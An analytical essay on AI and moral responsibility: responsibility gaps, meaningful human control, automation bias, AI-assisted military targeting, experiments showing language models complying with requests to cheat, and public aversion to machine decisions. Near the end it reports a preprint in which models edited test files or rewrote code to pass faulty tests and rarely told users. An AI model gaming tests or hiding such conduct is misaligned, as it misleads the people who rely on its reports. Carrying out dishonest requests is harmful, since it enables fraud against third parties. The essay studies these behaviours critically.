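Peter Königs accepts that machines may create responsibility gaps but sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes his argument to attack it. Königs thinks the most natural worry is that people whom nobody can blame have less reason to prevent harm, but he argues that a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A manufacturer that skips a safety test is still to blame for any resulting harm, however independently its machine acts, so it still has a reason to run the test.

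Champagne thinks this position contradicts itself. A hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody, but a calamity is by definition bad for someone. He thinks a "responsibility gap" is also bad by definition. Holding people responsible is good because it discourages them from doing harm, so being unable to hold them responsible must be bad.

A definition can't settle whether a responsibility gap would be bad. If "gap" only means that a machine did harm and nobody meets the conditions for blame, Königs can still ask whether that is bad. Champagne has a better case on a narrower definition. According to the review article *Responsibility Gaps*, a gap exists only where people have a strong, and probably justified, sense that someone should bear more responsibility than anyone can. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame. This definition also excludes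 cases that nobody minds. But it may exclude harm that occurred although everyone took proper care, and Königs could then do without the word.

The more important disagreement is about what counts as carelessness. Champagne argues that an autonomous machine's choices have no causal link to its maker, so even the most conscientious company could not foresee or limit them. He compares such a machine to the cartoon bullets in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which can choose their own direction. But anyone who armed police officers with these bullets would surely be to blame for what happened next. Champagne himself says that companies can refrain from releasing such machines, or publicly accept the consequences in advance. If a company ought to refrain and doesn't, it has done something wrong, which is close to Königs's view.

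How serious a gap is may depend on what the person harmed still lacks. An insurance fund could replace the applicant's lost income, and a better system could explain the refusal to her. But *Responsibility Gaps* points out that an explanation does not obviously make up for the absence of anyone to blame. If she wants somebody to admit wronging her, she may still have a complaint after getting both the money and the explanation.

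### What meaningful human control requires

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments have supported a principle called meaningful human control. It requires that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and therefore responsible for them. The principle became popular before anyone had explained exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it so that it would also apply to civilian systems.

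Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person's presence is enough for human control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but she lacks the information or the options to influence it. Their account adapts the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their actions, on which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to good reasons and is the person's own. Suppose a man's agoraphobia keeps him indoors while someone in the street needs his help. He recognises a good reason to go out, but his behaviour doesn't respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for controlling it.

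The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were near the target. Let *P* stand for "children are near the target". Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that:

1. If *P* were true, the system would register that *P*.
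2. If *P* were false, the system would not register that *P*.

The system must also act on the difference, and change its behaviour if the commander's reasons change. Good test results don't prove that it would. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by relying only on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

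The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. She must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold her responsible for its effects. She doesn't need to be in control at the last moment, just as the driver who knew about her epilepsy didn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, for instance, that a pilot must check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and that designers must make this check possible.

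The theory also suggests an answer to Danaher. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, and must accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. If she had an excellent reason to toss it, she can explain herself without deserving any blame. The same would be true of someone who uses a machine.

### Does the caseworker have control?

The benefit system probably fails the tracking condition for human control, even though a caseworker signs every letter. The legislature wanted to support people who cannot work reliably. Imagine two applicants who each have 12 good days a month. One has them all together, so an employer could plan around them, while the other never knows when the next one will come. If the system only counts good days as a proxy for reliability, it will treat both applicants alike, even though only the second is unable to work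 reliably.

The caseworker could make up for this, because the condition applies to the whole process, including the people in it. But she can do so only if the agency gives her enough time to see the difference between the two women.

The agency also has trouble meeting the tracing condition because, although someone signs every letter, nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for what it does. The caseworker knows that people may hold her responsible, but she doesn't know that the system handles intermittent illnesses badly. The engineers may know this but not expect to answer for refusals, and the director never asked about it.

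Meeting both conditions would not guarantee that the agency treats people well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. A government that wanted to deny money to people with intermittent illnesses could build a system that carried out its wishes accurately.

### Blame, boredom and good advice

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Danaher explains that users of self-driving technology may take the blame for a crash although they had no say in the design, while the companies that control the technology avoid it.

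The caseworker could do the same for her agency. If a newspaper reported the applicant's story, the agency could truthfully say that a member of staff had signed the refusal. Adding a human reviewer without giving her enough time or authority therefore provides someone to blame without improving the decisions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a similar problem with software that companies call autonomous. Such software often relies on largely hidden workers who correct its mistakes and may be exposed to liability. The paper adds that some systems act too fast for any human overseer to stop them.

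Even a reviewer who has enough time may not use it well. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations automation bias, and Danaher cites research on it from medicine and aviation. He thinks people defer partly to save mental effort. Suppose 4 in every 100 refusals are wrong and a file takes ten minutes to read. The caseworker must read for nearly 17 hours to find those four mistakes, assuming she notices them all. Her work on the other 96 files will change nothing, so she may well begin to skim.

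Deferring to the machine may even be sensible. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents the law professor Thomas Smith's argument about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgement. If the caseworker would be wrong about eight claims in a hundred and the system about four, she will do better on average to accept its answer whenever they disagree. Each of those decisions is sound, but after ten years she may have lost the ability to recognise a bad answer, and meaningful human control depends on that ability. The agency makes this more likely if it asks for reasons only from staff who depart from the recommendation.

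Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on the judgement of others partly on a lack of courage. Smith thinks this explanation doesn't fit the caseworker, who has made one reasonable decision after another, so telling her to be braver won't help. He thinks preserving judgement is a problem for the people who design institutions.

Formosa and Ryan thought it perverse to keep making worse decisions just to avoid losing a skill. Smith's reply would depend on whom the decision affects. Someone deciding about her own life can choose how much she values taking part in the decision. An official decides for other people, and Smith holds that they have a claim to a decision from an office that can answer for it. A judge may therefore use a machine's analysis, but she must adopt it as her own rather than merely sign it. This is a lot to ask of a caseworker who makes more mistakes than the machine.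 Smith also accepts that the benefits of human judgement will become harder to measure as machines improve.

An agency could keep its staff in practice by having them decide, say, one file in ten before they see the system's answer. It would also learn how often they disagree with the system. But this would not solve another problem Smith raises, which occurs when software prepares the record. If a program summarises the applicant's medical history and leaves out her bad weeks, the caseworker may think carefully about the summary without realising there was a difficult question to decide.

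### When delegation becomes abdication

A request for a summary matters too, though it looks much less serious than a request for a decision. The philosopher Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, introduces a classification of language-model uses that can show why. It groups uses by what people ask a model to do and how they use the answer, not just by sector or type of task. Its two dimensions are how much judgement people delegate and how much epistemic control they keep, which roughly means command of the knowledge behind the answer. The table applies both dimensions to some requests the caseworker might make.

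| Request | Judgement she delegates | Epistemic control she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Put a letter she has written into plain English | Little | High, since she knows what it should say |
| Summarise a file she has not read | Some, about what is important | Low, unless she checks the file |
| Say whether a claim meets the test, after she has read the file | A lot | High, since she can assess the answer |
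| Decide the claim and write the letter, with the file unread | Nearly all | Almost none |

Mühlhoff argues that people should use a language model only as a tool, which means they must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. If they don't meet these conditions, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication". The last request in the table clearly fails these conditions. The summary may fail them too, though it feels like clerical work. Mühlhoff's case studies concern automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration, and he finds that the design of an interface can hide how much judgement its users have delegated.

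The caseworker's request for an opinion on a file she has read is harder to classify. She has everything she needs to disagree with the model. But if she has agreed with it 500 times in a row, it may be impossible to tell from the records whether she judged each claim or had stopped trying. An agency could look at how long she spends on each file, or include a few wrong answers to see whether she notices.

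### Who is responsible for a strike?

In war, there may be very little time to judge, and nobody can reverse a killing. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of an operation against Iran in early 2026, and says that AI-assisted systems helped them work at this speed. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Many people presumably shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but no single commander could have examined them all properly. The article also describes a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones identified and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves after losing contact with their operators.

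Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one proposal that relies on careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures, and another that requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. An army using a drone that has lost its connection might satisfy the first proposal but not the second.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks that much of this debate has lost sight of ethics. She complains that, after at least a decade of research, people still focus on designing "responsible" systems that comply with the laws of war, though what is lawful is not always ethical. She traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin verb for making a pledge, and argues that it describes a relationship between persons, in which those who use force must regard the people they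 harm as human beings and be ready to answer to them. A word's origin proves little about ethics, but her view explains why an officer's name in a log might not be enough. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* likewise distinguishes traceability from accountability and, much like Danaher, holds that every option open to a military leader causes harm that leaves a moral residue.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) is more hopeful about procedures. Chateigner proposes safeguards that include named people who are accountable for particular roles, and audits that use tests the developers have not seen. Chateigner considers how such measures might have changed eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that each would address a real kind of failure but none is sufficient alone. Schwarz could accept all of these measures and still think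 they leave out the question of whether to fight this way.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller predicts that using machines to fight will eventually be more humane than using human soldiers. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accept that people will always have some role in these systems, but they expect that role to change and war to become less humane. *Crimes of Dispassion* expresses a related fear that replacing human labour with technology makes killing more dispassionate and therefore more common. This fear goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders.

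Schwarz would therefore ask whether current practices are likely to lead to a more violent future. Controlling each strike more carefully does not answer that question. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but made strikes so easy that armies carried out three times as many, civilian deaths would rise by half, even if a conscientious officer had approved every strike.

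## Do people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them?

Making someone answer for each decision solves only part of the problem if people are willing to ask a machine for things they wouldn't ask of a person. The director of the benefit agency, for example, might approve a stricter threshold for a machine to apply when he would never have ordered his staff to apply it.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments that test whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. It opens with cases from outside the laboratory. Ride-sharing algorithms set to maximise profit urged drivers to move elsewhere, which created an artificial shortage and pushed up fares. A tool for writing customer reviews turned vague requests into specific false claims, and American regulators took action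 against its seller. People who use such systems can often say they never asked for anything dishonest.

People who use a machine for a task may be less honest than if they did it themselves, or less honest than if they asked another person to do it. How they instruct the machine may also matter. The experimental results differ between these comparisons, so a general claim that "delegating to AI makes people cheat" is hard to assess without knowing which comparison is meant.

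### Ten rolls of a die

In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. Reporting them honestly earned 35 cents. The most a participant could earn by cheating was 60 cents, by reporting ten sixes, which was 25 cents more.

That is a tiny sum, but hundreds of studies have used the task, and Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that it predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. People tend to be more honest when the rolls are shown on a screen than when they roll in private, as they did in Leib and colleagues' experiment on advice, perhaps because they realise that the researchers can see each roll on the screen.

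The first study had 597 American participants, whom the researchers divided at random into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it differently:

- **Rules.** The participant stated, for each of the six possible results, which number the program should report.
- **Training data.** She chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. The reports in one set were all true, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the last were all sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, because programmers rarely inspect all of their data.
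- **A goal.** She set a dial with seven positions, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the second study, with 801 participants, people in the machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and the figures for that study include only them. The two studies had very similar results. The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first study, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

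| How people reported | Share who were honest | Interval in study 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% | 90–98% |
| Through rules | About 75% | 67–81% |
| Through training data | About 50% | 43–60% |
| Through a goal | About 15% | 8–19% |

The second study alone would be hard to interpret, because dishonest people might be more willing to delegate. The first study rules out this explanation, since its participants could not choose whether to delegate.

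The 15 per cent figure needs care because a participant counted as honest only if she turned the dial all the way to accuracy. A single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating, though it was worth only about four cents if the positions were evenly spaced. If everyone had set the dial at random, about 14 per cent (one in seven) would have counted as honest, compared with a third if everyone had chosen at random among the three sets of training data. So some of the difference between the two groups may come from the number of dishonest options they had. Participants who chose the middle of the dial may also have seen it as a sensible compromise between two respectable aims.

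The main findings of Köbis and colleagues held when they compared the numbers people reported instead of counting honest people, and when they relabelled the dial to run from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit". The way they classified people is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the relabelled dial still had middle positions, and a dial with only two positions might have given a rather different percentage.

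### Why would a vague instruction make cheating easier?

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by moral cost, their term for the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Most people want more money but also want to think well of themselves, and some will cheat only if they can do it without feeling like cheats.

Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly, while someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" only has to choose an ordinary business goal. In the experiment, the program picked a total between 35 and 60, depending on the dial, and altered randomly chosen reports until they added up to it, so the participant never had to decide which rolls to lie about. The agency's director would be in a similar position if his system had a dial between "accuracy" and "savings".

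People seem able to use this kind of cover even when they can roughly predict what the program will do. Participants saw an explanation of how the program worked before they gave their instructions. When the researchers showed the sets of training data to a separate group of people, the group's most common prediction of what the program would do was correct for every set. Participants in the main experiments presumably had a good idea of what they were asking for, even though they didn't have to say it.

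People were less honest the less they had to spell out, which fits this explanation. Some other findings fit it less well, such as the fall in honesty from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. These people's instructions were not vague, so something else about delegating must have made cheating easier. Perhaps it is easier to decide on a lie before any die is rolled and let a machine tell it than to look at a one and enter a six oneself, possibly several times.

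Köbis and colleagues also predicted that more people would delegate when they could do so by giving the machine training data or a goal, because these methods provide a better excuse. But about half delegated regardless of the method available. People may use an excuse when they have one but not go out of their way to find one. Or the task may have been too trivial for people to think much about who did it.

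The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study and found no clear pattern in the answers. A difference in these feelings would have been the most direct evidence that delegating makes cheating less morally uncomfortable. Instead, the researchers infer this from what people did. The inference is reasonable, because people who have found a comfortable way to cheat may be the least likely to report guilt, but it would be stronger if some measure of discomfort had changed along with the behaviour.

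### Do people ask more of a machine than of a person?

Instructions in ordinary language make it fairer to compare machines with people, because participants can give the same kind of instruction to either. In the third study, 390 participants did three tasks in random order: they reported die rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a human delegate, and wrote instructions for a chatbot. Afterwards they stated which number they had wanted each delegate to report for each of ten rolls.

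Participants classified about 25 per cent of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. GPT-4 classified 26 per cent that way, and human readers 40 per cent. Participants may have understated their dishonesty, or readers may have mistaken unclear instructions for dishonest ones. People did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of humans on any of these measures.

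This result doesn't fit well with the explanation based on vagueness. People who write instructions in their own words can be as vague as they like, and Köbis and colleagues had listed ordinary language among the methods that should make cheating easier. Yet requests to cheat were about as common as with explicit rules, and much rarer than with training data or the dial. People may readily accept a vague option that somebody else has prepared but not often write one themselves. If so, whoever designs the dial has considerable influence over how honest its users are.

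The fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35 per cent tax on whatever they declared. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity that most participants supported, whereas cheating on the die rolls only cost the researchers.

On average, people intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and would cost the Red Cross less than one cent per dollar earned. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points could be a lot of money in a national tax system, which is true if the finding also holds there.

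The evidence that people are less honest when they delegate to a machine than to a person is uncertain. Readers who did not know whether an instruction was for a human or a machine found no significant difference in how dishonest the instructions were. The difference appeared only in what participants later said they had intended. They may have intended slightly more dishonesty when instructing the machine and hidden it well, or they may have found it easier to admit using a machine to cheat than asking a person to do it. The researchers also excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited, whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, and another 41 who were probably bots.

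### Delegating to people is not innocent either

People may be more selfish when another person acts for them. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments on sharing money with a recipient. Some participants repeatedly chose how much to share, while others hired people to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired delegate chose, and in many cases close to nothing.

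Principals in such an experiment don't have to ask anyone to be mean, because they can hire the delegate who gives away the least. Köbis and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary study, where principals chose a delegate after seeing past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, both human and machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. These choices are better evidence than the instructions people wrote that people are especially willing to cheat through machines, although the principals already knew how each delegate had behaved.

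The effect of delegation depends partly on whether unfairness can be punished. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reviews several experiments on human delegates. Gawn and Innes found that offering people the option to delegate made them less generous, because some who would have shared when choosing directly hid behind the delegate. Bartling and Fischbacher found that this kind of harm largely disappeared when participants could punish unfair decisions. Principals delegated more often, since the delegate would take some of the punishment, but delegates tended to choose fairer outcomes, and the results were about as fair as without delegation.

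That protection probably would not work with machines, because the threat of punishment gives a human delegate a reason to resist a selfish principal but has no such effect on a pricing program. Punishing the principal might work instead, but only if other people can tell what she asked for, which is harder when she sets a dial.

The experiments on human delegates also affect how we should read the fall in honesty from 95 to 15 per cent. That fall is the difference between people who acted for themselves and people who set a goal for a machine. The first two studies had no group that set the same goal for a person. A sales director can give her staff a target and make it clear that she doesn't want to know how they reach it. Köbis and colleagues argue that machines let people give instructions in more ways, and that some of these encourage cheating. This seems right, but a group that used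 the dial to instruct human delegates would have shown how much of the effect is due to the machine.

### Who carries out the request?

Humans and machines differ much more clearly when they receive a dishonest request. For the die-roll task, the researchers recruited 975 people as delegates. Each handled four instructions and was paid for one of them, chosen at random, at five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Two of the ten rolls were already sixes, so a delegate who reported honestly when the principal wanted ten sixes gave up 40 cents. Another 869 people were delegates in the tax task, where they could earn up to a dollar for declaring roughly the amount the principal had in mind.

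Across the two tasks, human delegates complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, and many reported honestly instead. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development based its warning about compliant machines on this finding. When principals asked for honesty, both humans and machines overwhelmingly complied.

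The wording of the requests does not explain the gap. The researchers also gave people the instructions written for machines, and gave GPT-4 the instructions written for people, without telling either who the intended recipient was. GPT-4 still cheated on request and many people still refused. Köbis and colleagues again explain this by moral discomfort. A person who lies for someone else may feel dishonest even though the other person gets most of the profit, whereas a machine has no such discomfort to weigh against the instruction.

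The models complied with fewer requests to cheat on taxes, about 60 per cent on average. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the word "tax" evokes well-known norms. The models might also have treated the die rolls as a game in which reporting a six is a legitimate move. If so, the 98 per cent figure for die rolls reflects how the models understood the task more than how they would respond to a request for fraud. But 60 per cent is still a high rate of compliance with requests to hide income.

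To see what these rates could mean in practice, suppose that 1,000 people each have a delegate make a report for them. Of these, 900 ask for an honest report and get one, and the other 100 ask for as much cheating as possible.

| Who makes the reports | Requests to cheat carried out | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25 to 40 | 2.5 to 4% |
| Machines, at the rate for tax | About 60 | About 6% |
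| Machines, at the rate for die rolls | About 95 | About 9.5% |

The principals are equally dishonest in every row, but the number of false reports rises by at least half when machines do the work instead of people. The increase comes entirely from machines carrying out requests that some people would have refused.

Köbis and colleagues add that machines will probably lead people to delegate more often, so the total number of dishonest requests carried out could grow even if everyone's intentions stayed the same. With 2,000 delegations and the same proportion of bad requests, machines would carry out between 120 and 190. The concern is fair, but not all of these would be additional dishonesty, because some of the second thousand people would otherwise have made their own reports, and a few of them would have cheated. Machines may also keep better records than a human delegate's memory, as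 Köbis and colleagues acknowledge, and the prospect of an investigator reading the instructions might discourage some principals.

These experiments may also overstate people's willingness to refuse dishonest instructions. The human delegates were strangers doing a short online job, and they would never hear from the principal again. A junior accountant who refuses her manager's request to hide income could lose her job and her reference, so she might comply much more often than these participants did. The gap in compliance between humans and machines would then be smaller in an office than in the experiments.

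Even so, occasional refusals can matter a great deal. If the benefit agency's director told 50 caseworkers to reject valid claims, a single caseworker who objected could alert a journalist or a union. Using software that follows the same order on every claim removes that risk for the director.

### Can a warning stop it?

Köbis and colleagues tested whether guardrail messages, texts added to a language model's instructions to prevent unethical behaviour, would reduce cheating. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a more specific reminder that a false die-roll report is dishonest, and an outright ban, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They tried each message at the end of the principal's request and, separately, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company can give a model without its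 users seeing them.

In the die-roll task, GPT-4 refused most requests to cheat with each of the six combinations. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the researchers put the outright ban at the end of the request. Köbis and colleagues don't know why GPT-4 was easier to influence, but they suggest that its successors may have been more strongly optimised to please users.

The tax results were somewhat better. The outright ban at the end of the request again worked best, but milder messages placed there also produced mostly honest reports from every model except Llama. A reminder in the system prompt that inaccurate income reports are dishonest made no detectable difference.

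The most effective message, a ban on the specific lie, is also the hardest to use widely. People who want to cheat will not add such a ban to their own requests. A company could add one automatically, but someone would first have to know which lie to forbid. That is easy for software that only fills in tax returns, but for a general assistant it would mean trying to list every kind of fraud its users might think of.

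People who delegate may be easier to influence than models. At the end of both the third and fourth studies, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Honest participants had the strongest preference for this, but most of those who had cheated also preferred it. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or making it the default.

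But this preference may be a poor guide to how people will behave. When participants in the second study had the choice, about half of them delegated, though they used other kinds of instruction. And reporting ten die rolls takes only a minute or two, so participants had little reason to want help. Few people enjoy doing their taxes, and many would probably let a machine do them.

The researchers also recommend avoiding designs that let principals easily claim they did not know how the machine would interpret an instruction. The benefit agency could follow this advice by requiring its director to approve a written rule, such as a maximum number of good days per month, before any system applied it. He might still approve a harsh rule, since a quarter of the people who wrote rules in the experiments cheated. But he would have to read the rule first, and a court could read it too.

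### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied the use of autonomous vehicles in situations where individual and collective interests conflict. Their computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). People cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove themselves. De Melo and colleagues explain that programming in advance makes short-term selfish rewards less salient.

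Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the opposite result, because earlier work on human intermediaries suggested that representatives make people more selfish.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar effect in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything. If everyone puts in 2 units per round, the pot reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20.

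When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when players set up their own programs, 7 of 8 did. The samples are small, and the groups that played for themselves came from an earlier experiment. If two more of those groups had succeeded, the gap would have nearly closed, so it could be due to chance.

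The players' choices of program are more informative. The researchers compared them with a model's predictions, which were based on how people had played the game themselves. More players than predicted chose the program that always paid the maximum, and fewer chose the one that never paid anything. The programs were named with letters, so players weren't choosing one for its flattering name. Of the 48 people who set up their own program, only about 8 per cent made one that never paid.

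Fernández Domingos and colleagues think a program works as a commitment device, holding people to a plan they might otherwise abandon. A player who intends to contribute may stop when she sees others giving less, because she feels betrayed or fears being exploited, but a program does not have these feelings. In groups of three people and three programs, the people could still change their minds each round, and only 11 of 16 groups reached the target, about the same proportion as all-human groups.

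In another of de Melo's studies, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, participants were fairer when they acted through a program, but they were just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. The improvement may therefore come from planning ahead, which doesn't require a machine.

Planning ahead can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules for the die-roll program also planned ahead, and they became less honest. Planning probably helps drivers and players in the disaster game because they decide before temptations arise along the way. In the die-roll task, the temptation is the extra 25 cents, which people can see just as clearly when they write a rule, so planning only spares them the discomfort of telling each lie.

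Cooperation in the disaster game is also partly self-interested. A player whose program never pays is more likely to lose her own money, while a participant who cheats on the die rolls risks nothing. Programs do not seem to make people kinder when interests conflict more sharply. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed programs to be more selfish than people usually are when dealing with each other directly.

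The benefit agency's director resembles the die-roll participants more than the players in the disaster game. A stricter threshold immediately saves money in his budget, and the people it harms cannot make him lose anything in return.

### Small sums and old models

The stakes in all of Köbis and colleagues' experiments were low, and it is not obvious which way this affects the results. With only 25 cents at stake, people had little to gain by lying, which may be why 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. With a thousand dollars at stake, more of them might cheat directly, and the gap between acting alone and using a machine could shrink. But people may also have turned the dial towards profit because a few cents seemed harmless, and they might hesitate to do so for larger sums.

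All the participants were Americans recruited online. The samples roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but in the first study 88 per cent had some education beyond high school. Köbis and colleagues note that honesty and moral intuitions vary between cultures, and that their tasks had no social side. Participants could not collude with colleagues or learn from a delegate's past behaviour, and they had no reputation to worry about.

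The results within this setting look fairly solid. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, the second study closely reproduced the first, and the tax study again found the gap in compliance, using a different task. However, the same team ran all these checks, and a replication by an independent group with other participants and larger sums would be a stronger test. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will most likely increase as people use more artificial delegates, because developers design these systems to please their users. This is plausible for compliance, but it goes beyond the evidence on principals, who asked machines for little or no more cheating than they asked of people.

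The compliance figures are also the most likely to be out of date. The researchers ran their guardrail tests on the die-roll task in January 2025, using models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models might refuse more often because developers have trained them to recognise fraud, or less often because they are better at completing whatever task they receive. The figures for human delegates should stay accurate for longer.

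*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a preprint from October 2026, tested whether AI models cheat when nobody asks them to. It gave them coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because the tests for checking the code were wrong. Some models edited the test file or rewrote their solution to pass the faulty test, and putting models under pressure raised the odds of cheating by about three quarters. Models' answers about whether they would take shortcuts in imagined dilemmas were only weakly related to whether they cheated, though that relationship is very uncertain because so few models were tested.

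The preprint examined 264 episodes in which one of three models cheated, and the model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them. Someone who gives such a model a vague goal may therefore get a dishonest result without asking for it or knowing about it. The participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could at least guess what the program would do.

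## Do people accept machine decisions, and whom do they blame for them?

Other people's reactions could still restrain someone who is happy to let a machine cheat for him. The benefit agency's director gains little from a harsher system if the public refuses to accept its decisions, or blames him for them as much as for his own.

### A doctor or a computer

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering decisions in medicine, driving, parole and the use of military drones. In one scenario, a car has hit a child and damaged his spine. An operation could save him from paralysis, but it has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and the hospital can't reach his parents. Bigman and Gray told some participants that a doctor decided to operate and others that a computer did. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for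 that doctor or computer to make the decision.

| Decision | Rating if a person decides | Rating if a computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| The operation, if the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The operation, if the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

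People found the computer less acceptable even when its decision turned out well, so they weren't just reacting to bad results. They could still have doubted its competence, since one successful operation doesn't show that the computer usually gets such decisions right.

Bigman and Gray told participants how often a doctor and a computer succeeded. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. But when each participant rated only one of the two, a higher success rate did not significantly change how acceptable they found it. People seem able to overcome their dislike of a machine when they are shown how it compares with a human, but someone who receives a letter from a benefit agency is unlikely to be shown that comparison.

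Most people also seem content for a machine to help. Of 100 participants who chose who should decide about the operation, 64 picked the doctor with a recommendation from the computer, 32 picked the doctor alone, and 4 picked the computer.

Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they think machines lack a complete mind. Participants rated each decision-maker's ability to think, which included planning and communicating, and to feel, which included pain and fear. The parole computer scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while a human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. In most of the studies that measured these ratings, both statistically accounted for part of the aversion. Ordinary opinion therefore seems fairly close to Véliz's view that a being must be able to feel to act for moral reasons.

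But these are correlations, and participants who disliked the idea of a computer deciding may have rated its mind low for that reason. A better test is to change how much feeling people see in the machine, which Bigman and Gray did with a computer that spoke expressively and described its own emotions. Its rating for feeling rose only from 1.14 to 1.95, and people found its making decisions hardly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional machine unsettles people, which could have cancelled out any benefit. Because the rating rose so little, the study can't show how people would react to a machine they believed could feel.

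The aversion also affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* that people thought less of an assessment when it came from an algorithm than when an identical one came from a person.

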